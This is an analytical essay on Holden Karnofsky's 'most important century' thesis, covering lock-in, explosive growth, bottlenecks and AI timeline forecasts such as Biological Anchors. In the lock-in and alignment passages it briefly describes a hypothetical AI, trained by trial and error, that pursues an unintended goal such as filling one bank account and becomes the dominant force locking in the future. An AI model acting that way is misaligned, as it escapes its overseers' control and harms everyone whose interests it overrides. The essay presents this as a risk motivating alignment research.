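# Holden Karnofsky's defence of the "most important century" thesis on the Dwarkesh Podcast

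## The interview and the thesis it examines

The "most important century" thesis is the claim that artificial intelligence developed this century could quickly bring about a radically different and lasting future, which people alive now have a last chance to shape. Its best-known advocate is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar. Through GiveWell he met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the three started Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which makes grants from the couple's fortune. Karnofsky set out the thesis in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, in *The Most Important Century*, a series of eleven posts and several appendices.

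Dwarkesh Patel, then early in his podcasting career, questioned Karnofsky about the thesis for almost two hours. He released the conversation on 3 January 2023, when his show was still called The Lunar Society, and it is now titled *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. At the end, Patel admitted that he had been nitpicking throughout and said that looking for objections had left him a little more convinced of the thesis.

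The interview was probably recorded some weeks before it came out. Patel gave no recording date, but Karnofsky described the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, alongside Moskovitz and Tuna, as a donor trying to do as much good as possible. Neither man mentioned the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (Wiblin 2022). This suggests that they spoke before the collapse, and therefore before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. The AI systems that impressed Karnofsky were GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and Minerva, a Google model that got difficult maths problems right about half the time.

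Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with its own podcast, that his team was making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" based on this hypothesis. Open Philanthropy's grants in this area included $30 million to OpenAI. The reasoning behind these decisions existed mostly in conversations, on whiteboards and in circulating documents, where sceptics could not examine it. He wrote the series largely to put the whole case in one place. Karnofsky later moved to Anthropic, and Greenberg (2025) reported in *The most important century* that he works there on the company's policy for handling the dangers of increasingly capable models.

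### Four premises

Reduced to its steps, the argument that Karnofsky gave Patel runs as follows:

1. More likely than not, this century will see AI that can do all the key tasks humans do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".
2. PASTA would speed up science and technology enormously, packing the equivalent of thousands of years of change into a much shorter time.
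3. The result could be a very stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy, in which humans as we know them no longer direct events.
4. People living this century therefore have the last chance to shape how that happens.

The acceleration comes from a feedback loop familiar in growth economics, in which ideas produce resources and resources produce more ideas. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many people would find a galaxy-wide civilisation plausible if humanity had 100,000 years to build it. He thinks the acceleration from PASTA could shorten that to ten years, or one.

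To make such a future easier to picture, Karnofsky describes digital people, fully conscious simulated persons who live in virtual environments and whom a computer could copy, run at different speeds or reset. A world of digital people might have no disease or material poverty, or it might give whoever controlled the environments absolute power over everyone inside. The thesis does not depend on digital people, because misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend, could also become the main force in world events. Karnofsky finds it very unclear whether the outcome would be good or bad. In his summary page on Cold Takes, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he attributes most of the ideas to colleagues at Open Philanthropy and to years of discussion with effective altruists, a community that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources.

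### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Patel read Karnofsky a passage he had written in 2014, when he sounded very different. In it, Karnofsky said that he understood the situation in Africa and saw a way to do a lot of good there, but did not understand the far future or see a way to improve it. The passage comes from an edited email exchange with two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early organisation concerned with the dangers of AI (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014).

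In those emails, Karnofsky declined to put any probability on the dangers. He argued that someone who has studied global health but not the far future should give to global health until that changes. He wrote that a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week helping it should probably spend the week working as a dentist. He had little patience with people who multiplied a tiny probability by astronomical stakes and declared the matter settled. But his views later changed less than the quotation about Africa suggests. He already suspected that the field was short of money, and in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (January 2014), he called existential risks "a great opportunity" for donors and expected to fund something.

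He gave Patel two reasons for the change. He estimated that more than half of it came from continuing to work on the problem until he knew what research might reduce the risk and what people could do about it. Nearly half came from deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that had begun to succeed at many unrelated tasks. Once he could imagine developers reaching PASTA by enlarging their existing kind of system, he could also think concretely about what might go wrong with it.

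The dates limit how much the second reason can explain. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists but now considered it important. That same year, he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make it a major priority. GPT-3 came out in 2020. If deep learning helped change his mind, it was through its early results, and the language models he discussed with Patel can only have strengthened a view he already held.

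Karnofsky seems to have kept one part of his 2014 outlook. His case depends on a large chance that we live in the most important century. When he discussed the series with 80,000 Hours, he said he was not sure a 0.1% chance would justify much of the same work.

Patel also read out a second line from 2014, asking whether even the "upper crust of humanity" had a record of working out the kinds of things MIRI claimed to have worked out. Luke Muehlhauser had written that line in a list of quick tests an outsider might use to judge MIRI, and he conceded that MIRI mostly failed them. Karnofsky answered anyway. He said that in 2014 he would have told people that nobody had ever said anything useful about events several decades off. He had since looked at how past futurists did and thought their record "fine", which is modest praise but enough for a philanthropist who expects nine in ten projects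 to fail.

### Lock-in

Karnofsky argues that this century could matter more than later ones because it could lead to lock-in, a state of civilisation so stable that its rulers or values no longer change. Even a very fast transition would not be enough by itself, because if people in 2200 could undo whatever happened in 2080, their choices would count for as much.

In the lock-in appendix to Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers why the many emperors who would have liked to stop their societies from changing never managed it. Rulers age and die, and a lot changes in the handover. Each new generation has somewhat different values. No government has been able to watch everything its subjects do, and a bad harvest or a change of climate can upset any regime. As he reminded Patel, new technologies and ideas also keep appearing, so the most powerful country today may not be the most powerful tomorrow.

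Advanced technology could weaken every one of these. Medicine might end ageing, and digital people need never age, so a ruler could stay in power for ever. A population that had filled its territory and did not die would have no new generation to replace it. Whoever ran the computers behind a virtual environment could monitor and alter everything in it, and could copy themselves to help police it. Digital people would need few physical resources, so they might not face shortages for billions of years. If most scientific discoveries had already been made, no new invention would shift the balance of power. Small random changes would remain, but a digital society could keep many copies of whatever it wanted to preserve and use them to reverse any alteration, much as computers correct errors in stored data. Karnofsky takes this last idea from informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

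War and rivalry between states are harder to rule out, because better technology helps attackers too. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies more with possibilities than with arguments. A developer who reached PASTA a few months before everyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and never face a serious rival again. The major powers might agree to divide the galaxy between them. Settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time, since an open society has to keep rejecting it, while a society that accepts it for even a few years may never get out. This argument works only if lock-in can withstand every outside threat, which Hanson disputes.

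Karnofsky lists the lock-in claim as one of the two weakest points in the series, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". When Patel asked for the odds of lock-in given transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring the world into a qualitatively different future), Karnofsky offered "a quarter, a third, a half" and said he was making the numbers up.

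Patel then asked whether locking in a reasonably good future would be so bad. Karnofsky thought it mostly would, because he wants to keep options open, though he could imagine one permanent rule that no single person may hold all the power. Patel next asked about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. If it prevents drift from human values, he asked, might it lock in the flawed values that people hold today?

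Karnofsky replied that he sees alignment mainly as a way to avoid an accident. Developers train AI systems by trial and error, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and they might unknowingly produce a system whose goal is to put as much money as possible into one bank account. If such a system became more powerful than humans, it would lock in a future unrelated to anything people care about. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't address much of Patel's worry, because a system that reliably follows instructions gives lasting power to whoever gives them. Karnofsky granted that humans with well-behaved AI might still lock in something terrible.

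### Whether anyone can test "most important"

A more basic objection is that the thesis is too vague to be true or false. Ranking centuries requires either a measure of importance or a criterion that a century clearly meets or fails, and the slogan contains neither. The word "could" also leaves the probability unspecified. Readers can agree with such a claim because each assumes the version that seems reasonable to them, and an advocate under pressure can always switch to a milder one.

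Karnofsky partly addresses this in another appendix to Cold Takes, where he separates two meanings of the thesis. In the modest version, this is the most important century for humanity because humans as we know them cease to be the main force in world events, and people now have the best opportunity to influence what follows. In the ambitious version, it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy because enough of that life's values become locked in. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gives the modest version at least a 50% chance and the ambitious version at least 25%. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, so the overall chances are at least about one in three and one in six. By his own rough numbers, he is warning of a serious possibility that he need not consider the most likely outcome.

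The modest version gives a rough criterion. Once humans are no longer the main force in events, no later century can offer them a better chance to steer, which settles the comparison with the future. The comparison with the past is harder, because the first farmers also influenced everything that came after them. Karnofsky replies in a footnote that the effects of their actions were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of people close to the transition. "Important" therefore means something like "offering the most deliberate influence", though he never quite puts it that way. This definition assumes that people today can tell which way to steer, and he has doubts about that.

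The ambitious version is weaker. Karnofsky argues that this century would qualify even if the future stayed free and unpredictable, as long as lock-in had been a real alternative, because the century would have decided between the two. It is hard to think of much that could happen after PASTA that would count against such a broad claim. He also says he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call, and would consider the series "importantly right" even if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. A critic can fairly call that a way to avoid being proved wrong, but it protects only the title. The predictions can still fail if PASTA does not arrive by 2100, or if it does and research stalls on some step that machines cannot speed up instead of accelerating dramatically.

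## Whether this century is unusual and whether growth could explode

Patel suspected that people in many ages have believed they were living at the decisive moment. If so, he asked, shouldn't everyone start with a very low prior (the probability one gives a claim before looking at the evidence) that anyone who says this is right? Karnofsky wasn't sure the belief is that common. He granted that most people who hold it will be wrong, because many want to think they matter, and that this could apply to him too. But he objected to dismissing the thought every time, since people who really did live at such a time would then dismiss it as well. He thought people who have it should take it reasonably seriously and keep to ordinary ethics, without lying or breaking the law for the sake of the future.

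This advice about conduct doesn't make the claim any likelier. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) quantified the doubt. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do then by spending resources directly instead of investing them. Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come, a low figure if humanity settles other stars. The chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is then one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false, whereas the factor for a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance is about three.

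MacAskill concludes that a chain of informal arguments ending in "we live at the most influential time" has probably gone wrong somewhere. He also found an example that suits Patel. Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Li Si had a point, since the conquest did unify China.)

Karnofsky told Patel that in 2014 this suspicion was his main objection, ahead of anything specific about AI. He answers that the present is already very strange by uncontroversial measures. The world economy has grown far faster in the last couple of centuries than ever before. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that such books may favour the recent past. Anyone who expects humanity to settle the galaxy in 5,000 years,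 or even 100,000, already believes that people alive today came remarkably early.

When Patel asked whether the argument that we live in a strange time was meant as evidence that transformative AI is coming, Karnofsky called it "just a response to an objection". He said it should make the AI claim a moderate update rather than a revolution in someone's thinking. Fast growth therefore gives a reader who finds the AI forecasts unconvincing no reason to change their mind. Patel also asked what would be left if someone proved that deep learning could not get much further. Karnofsky said that people should still look hard for the next big thing, as someone 300 years ago should ideally have been thinking about the steam engine.

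### From millions of centuries to eighty

If the most important century could be any of millions, it is very unlikely to be this one. Karnofsky argues that this century is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. If we therefore start with a one in 80 chance that this century is the most important, we can reach 10% with evidence that is about nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Reaching 30% takes a ratio of about 34. With a starting chance of one in a million, even 10% requires a ratio above 100,000.

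The step works only if the most important century has to be a fast-growing one. MacAskill accepts some of this, and considers fast growth the strongest argument against his own position. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to hit on the particular inventions that decide the future. But even if one is only 10% confident that the most important century is among those 80, the starting chance is one in 800. Reaching 10% then takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 90, which is still far less than ten million.

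MacAskill's main reservation is that fast growth does not distinguish this century from others in the next few thousand years. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable, and that influence has tended to rise with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to leave any charitable money to later generations. People in 2300 might see today's donors in much the same way. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

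Patel raised the Industrial Revolution, which is a useful test of whether anyone at the start of such a change could help it go well. Karnofsky suggested that Enlightenment thinkers did, by working out ideas about rights and liberty in a country that was about to become very powerful. Patel replied that they weren't anticipating industry, and that someone who was might have ended up with Karl Marx's politics. If "important" means offering the most deliberate influence, as Karnofsky's case needs it to, then fast growth is a poor proxy, because a lot can change without anyone being able to direct it.

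Patel also asked about the century that had "8 percent growth because of the Industrial Revolution", and Karnofsky readily agreed that it would look more special than ours, but there was no such century. Growth of 8% a year for 100 years would make an economy about 2,200 times larger. Karnofsky writes in *This Can't Go On* that annual world growth has generally ranged from slightly below zero to about 7%, and that the two fastest centuries so far are the twentieth and the twenty-first.

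### Running out of atoms

The figure of 80 comes from a calculation that Karnofsky took from Robin Hanson. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, so after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as big as the whole world's today, so growth at today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries or so. MacAskill's version of the calculation implies about a thousand times fewer atoms, but at 2% growth that would bring the limit forward by only about 350 years.

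Patel objected that growth might slow to 0.5% a year. He thought the economy would then reach the limit in about 25,000 years, by which time people could have reached the next galaxy. The correct figure is about 32,000 years. Karnofsky said during the interview that the calculation sounded wrong, but he had no better number.

Expanding to other galaxies wouldn't sustain this growth for long either. The volume a civilisation can reach at the speed of light grows with the cube of time, so it increases eightfold when the time doubles. An economy growing at 0.5% a year becomes eight times larger in about 420 years. During the second 32,000 years, it would grow by another factor of roughly 10⁷⁰, while the reachable volume would grow only eightfold. Even using all the atoms in the observable universe, around 10⁸⁰, would extend the growth by less than 5,000 years.

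Karnofsky had a better reply to Patel than the arithmetic. He argued that if growth falls to 0.5% and stays there, as in Patel's scenario, the present will look even more unusual, because the couple of centuries at 2% will be the fastest-changing period humanity ever had.

A more serious objection is that economic value need not depend on the number of atoms, since people might keep getting richer by finding better uses for the same matter. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies by supposing, absurdly, that the best second of someone's life was worth a year of the world's output. He then imagines a person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this level of value in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

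Karnofsky concedes that this argument is not a proof. It also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of what people value, and he puts off discussing the alternative. The alternative is quite plausible, because statisticians calculate real growth by comparing each year with the one before. They could keep recording 2% growth for ever without anyone's life becoming 10⁷⁰ times better. His point about energy is harder to dispute. He cites an estimate that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

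Karnofsky explains in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* why a limit thousands of years away matters today. He tries to think like an observer who has watched the planet for billions of years, to whom fast growth has only just begun. The calculation rules out the future most people vaguely assume, in which things carry on much as they are. It leaves stagnation, collapse and a further explosion in growth as possibilities, but doesn't show how likely each one is. Karnofsky told Patel that growth seems to be slowing and will probably keep slowing by default, so the case for an explosion needs a separate argument.

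### The feedback loop

The possibility of explosive growth comes from a feedback loop between ideas and resources. The loop used to run through population: more resources supported more people, who had more ideas. It broke a couple of hundred years ago, when people stopped having more children as they got richer, so extra resources made them wealthier instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restore the loop, because anyone with more money could buy more chips and run more artificial researchers.

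Suppose that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, starting at 2% a year. The economy first doubles after 25 years, when it is growing at 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total time approaches 50 years, and the equation reaches infinity at that point. With steady 2% growth, every doubling takes 35 years, so the equation never reaches infinity. No real economy can become infinite, so Karnofsky takes the result to mean the fastest growth possible until physical limits intervene, which would happen within 250 years if the economy doubled annually and within 20 if it doubled monthly.

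David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted an accelerating curve of this general kind to thousands of years of economic history. Projected forward, the curve reaches infinity this century. Critics dispute whether the curve is the right shape. Hanson, for instance, models the past as a few long eras of steady growth (foraging, farming, industry) with abrupt jumps between them. On that model, another jump is possible, but its timing is hard to predict. The figures for early history are also rough estimates.

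The curve also fits recent history poorly. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that an explosion would arguably be "right on trend", but he told Patel that he doesn't expect one by default, because the loop broke. The second position is better. If the loop stopped working two centuries ago, Roodman's curve describes what might happen if AI restarts it, but is little help in predicting whether AI will.

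Ideas also get harder to find. Karnofsky compares them to gold, where people mine the easiest deposits first. Adding researchers therefore doesn't speed up progress proportionally, and the restored loop produces explosive growth only if researchers' numbers and abilities grow quickly enough to compensate. Karnofsky and Spencer Greenberg discussed why output per researcher falls as fields mature, and whether large numbers of AI systems could speed up research, on the Clearer Thinking podcast in August 2025.

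### Bottlenecks

Karnofsky calls bottlenecks the best criticism of his thesis. AI might do almost everything in research and still have to wait for a human, a regulator or an experiment that can't be sped up. The overall speed-up is the original time divided by the new time, so these delays limit it. If the tasks that took 99% of the original time go 1,000 times faster and the rest don't change, the whole process runs about 91 times faster. If only 90% speeds up, it runs about 10 times faster.

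Some of these numbers are consistent with Karnofsky's thesis. At 91 times the present speed, a century of research would take 13 months, and even at 10 times it would take a decade. If AI couldn't speed up one per cent of the work, most of Karnofsky's picture would still hold. The thesis is much weaker if that share is a third or a half. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code is a little over a third of the work of releasing software, and that AI makes it 2.8 times faster. Releases would rise by only about 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by less than 60%, until AI also took over testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

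Karnofsky replies that AI need not automate the whole economy. In his post on this weak point, he suggests that it might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, which would each help produce more of the others. He told Patel that a vast population of artificial thinkers could also look for ways around whatever slowed them down, for example by simulating experiments.

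Patel objected that energy and AI are probably the hardest things to automate, since humans only started working on them recently. Karnofsky thought the hard jobs would be those that depend on trust or a human presence, such as nursing or making a business deal. But he also said that robotics was lagging badly and that taking the cap off a water bottle might be among the last tasks to be automated. This is in tension with a plan that needs robots to dig mines and build factories.

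The economists Philip Trammell and Korinek give Patel's side some support in their review of the field. They conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. If they are right, robots matter more than Karnofsky's focus on research suggests.

Much of the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. An abundant input can largely replace a scarce one if the elasticity is above one, but the scarce input limits output if it is below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put it at 0.3 for the tasks that make up the US economy, which makes the scarce tasks "weak links". On that assumption, if AI did a third of the economy's work (their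 rough figure for all cognitive labour) with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%. Jones often points out that people today have about 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone told in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

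Jones and Tonetti then model automation spreading and feeding back into research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This second scenario deserves more attention because it comes from economists who emphasise bottlenecks, yet growth still explodes well before 2100, though over decades rather than the ten years or less that Karnofsky thinks possible.

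Neither scenario is very reliable. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. If automation was actually half as fast as they estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth could explode much sooner. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also expect an explosion once the last weak links are gone, and disagree mainly about how long that will take.

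In AI research, the scarce input might be computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies split their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per researcher, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On this estimate, more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion driven by software alone looks possible. But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best current models instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips.

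They had 27 data points and assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, so their study can't settle the matter. It also holds the supply of chips fixed, whereas Karnofsky's loop includes making more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* treats the loops separately, and gives better software about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, better chip designs 65%, and greater chip production 80%. These are judgements, but the order makes sense, because the loop with the best odds is also the one slowed by the need to build factories.

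Karnofsky's vast population of thinkers faces a further limit, because a million researchers can't do a million years of work in one year if each step depends on the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers adds the same boost however many there already are. It still predicts that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

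### What has happened so far

Karnofsky told Patel that he could imagine "really wacky stuff" arriving before self-driving cars, because regulators might hold the cars back. The cars came first, and Waymo now runs a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities. He offered this only as a possibility, so the outcome doesn't count for much against him, but the comparison was his example of how research could advance faster than regulated work on public roads.

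Growth in the wider economy has not exploded yet. Jones still describes US growth as stable at roughly 2% a year, whereas explosive growth would mean the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. The US rate fits Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. In their fast scenario, income per person would already be growing by about 4% a year, and by more than 6% in 2030, so the two should be easy to tell apart by the end of the decade.

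## When transformative AI might arrive

In *AI Timelines*, a 2021 post in his series, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He told Patel only that the chance of PASTA this century was "more than 50-50", a weaker claim that is consistent with the earlier forecast.

He based this on how fast AI systems have improved, surveys of AI researchers, a report on "semi-informative priors", and Biological Anchors, a forecast that compares the computation needed to train AI with the computation that brains do. Open Philanthropy produced both reports and used such work in its grantmaking. Recent progress doesn't yield a probability, but the other inputs do:

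| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Biological Anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | more than 10% | about 50% | about two in three |

### Progress, surveys and priors

Karnofsky compared the AI of the time with AI 10 and 50 years earlier, and found it plausible that AI would do everything human researchers do "pretty soon". He was struck by how little special training the new abilities required. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in a text, yet people got it to write poems, tell stories and answer trivia questions. Comparing AI over time is a reasonable way to judge the direction of progress, but it doesn't show how much more progress is needed.

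The survey's results are close to Karnofsky's numbers, though he puts limited trust in it. Researchers who answered a slightly different question gave much later dates, and he suspects they hadn't thought very hard about the topic. Building AI is also a different skill from forecasting it, and he compares relying on AI researchers for dates to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

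No established field studies when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky thinks there may not be time to wait for hundreds of experts to argue it out, as climate scientists have in their field, though a sceptic might prefer to wait. He also hopes that publicity will attract anyone who can refute him. These are good reasons to investigate his claim, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

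The semi-informative priors report starts only from how long people have tried to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computing power have gone into the attempt, and the fact that it hasn't succeeded. The field dates only from 1956, and investment has grown so quickly that most of the effort ever put into AI is recent, so the lack of success so far is weaker evidence of future failure than a long record would be.

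Even so, the central estimate is only 20% by 2100. That counts against putting the chance at one in a thousand, but it doesn't support Karnofsky's own figure of two in three. To get there from 20%, he needs further evidence that is eight times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't, and he relies mostly on Biological Anchors for that evidence.

### How Biological Anchors works

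Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a system about as powerful as a human brain. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. With his simplified numbers, one of her six estimates, for a system that has to learn tasks lasting a few hours, works roughly like this:

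1. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each fires once a second and each firing counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra multiplies this by ten, in case AI uses computation less efficiently.
2. A network of that size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. Larger networks need more examples, and training costs more if a system must work for hours before it finds out whether it did well. Going by earlier systems, training would take about 10³³ operations.
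3. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.
4. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the necessary computation every two to three years, and cheaper chips to halve its price every two and a half. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years.
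5. If algorithms also take two and a half years, the total cost halves every 15 months. By 2040 it is about $150 billion and the largest budget is about $180 billion, so somebody can afford it.

Cotra repeated this from other starting points, including the computation that a human brain does while growing up (about 10²⁴ operations before adjustments) and the computation of all animal brains in evolutionary history (about 10⁴¹). She gave each estimate a wide margin of error, weighted them by plausibility, and reserved 10% for the possibility that they were all too low. The probability by a given year is the share of this combined range that someone could afford by then. It comes to 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

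An error in the size of the task shifts the date much less than an error in how fast costs fall. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra centred the estimate for tasks of this length on about 3 × 10³⁴ operations, 30 times the figure above. Using that estimate in the example delays the date by less than four years, because the cost falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year relative to the budget.

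In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says he suspects Cotra's dates are too late, mainly because someone could find a cheaper method. He still kept his forecast close to hers because he prefers to be cautious about such a large claim.

### Whether anyone can forecast this

Patel wondered whether an eight-step method had more sources of error than Isaac Asimov's free guesses about the future. He said that many of the inputs were uncertain by several orders of magnitude and that the method might be missing an unnoticed ninth or tenth step.

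Karnofsky replied that the report was only one input, and gave a simpler version of its argument. He said nobody had yet built an AI system that did as much computation as a human brain, so it was unsurprising that AI couldn't do everything humans can. On most estimates, somebody will be able to afford to build and train such a system this century. This argument avoids many of the report's doubtful steps but loses most of the information about timing. It still assumes that enough computing power will produce human abilities.

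Patel then asked whether anyone had ever used a calculation based on biology to predict when a new AI capability would arrive. The challenge came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led MIRI and had argued with Karnofsky in the 2014 emails. Karnofsky thought the answer might be yes, but he mostly rejected the question because the field is only a few decades old, few people in it have tried to forecast anything, and he wasn't claiming great precision. He asked in return whether anyone had ever used Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning to predict the end of the world. The small sample limits how much past failures can prove, but it is equally poor evidence that the method works.

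Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from 2021. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can read the first off a graph but knows little about the other two. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to work out a date without knowing today's minimum.

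Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both cite Hans Moravec, a roboticist who made a similar calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Karnofsky told Patel that Moravec had predicted human-level AI "around 2020", and that this would look remarkably good if it arrived by 2030, which he called plausible. Yudkowsky's essay puts the prediction at about 2010, and Karnofsky's written *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* gives 2010–2020. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, 42 years after the book's publication, a forecast of 32 years would be fairly good, but a forecast of 22 would be only about half the true figure. Supercomputers had reached the speed Moravec thought necessary by 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

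Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which fits Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always expect AI in 30 years. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely. He adds that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades, which is true only if AI arrives roughly when he expects.

Karnofsky's main written defence is in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't use the brute-force training that Cotra describes, and that suitable training data may be harder to get than computing power. But he argues that once brute force becomes affordable, someone will probably have used it or found something cheaper. He therefore treats Cotra's report as a guide to when people should start to be surprised that transformative AI hasn't arrived. He could sympathise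 with anyone who put the chance of its arrival between 10% and 50% by 2036, 25% and 75% by 2060, or one in three and 90% by 2100. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work, and expected a scaled-up GPT model to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

Patel also brought up forecasters in the 1970s, who were too pessimistic about oil and food because they couldn't foresee the technology that would help. Karnofsky wasn't convinced that the mistake was unavoidable, since people had kept finding new resources as the population grew. He finds most past forecasting "deeply unserious", so he doesn't think its failures show that careful forecasters must fail too. Cotra's report is now old enough to provide some evidence on whether careful forecasters do better.

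### How the forecast has fared

Alexander reviewed the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra expected progress to come from increasing computing power, and it did. She was also close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Mostly because of this, effective computing power (computation adjusted for how well algorithms use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

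If algorithms improve by 200% a year in the example above, somebody can afford the training in about 2030 instead of 2040. John Crox also got about 2030 when he put recent data into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Davidson's update had originally given 2043.

Cotra had started from a study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress on a harder task would be slower, but it turned out to be faster, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on the simpler task. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this input.

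Most of the error came from one number in a step Cotra had included, rather than from a missing step, which was Patel's worry. Yudkowsky was right that ignorance about algorithms could make the forecast wrong, and that Cotra's date was too late. However, the new approach to AI that he expected has not appeared, and language models have improved far beyond the point where he thought they would stall.

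In his own 2022 test, Alexander changed several of the model's assumptions at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the model look robust, but he had made some assumptions more optimistic and others less, so their effects partly cancelled out.

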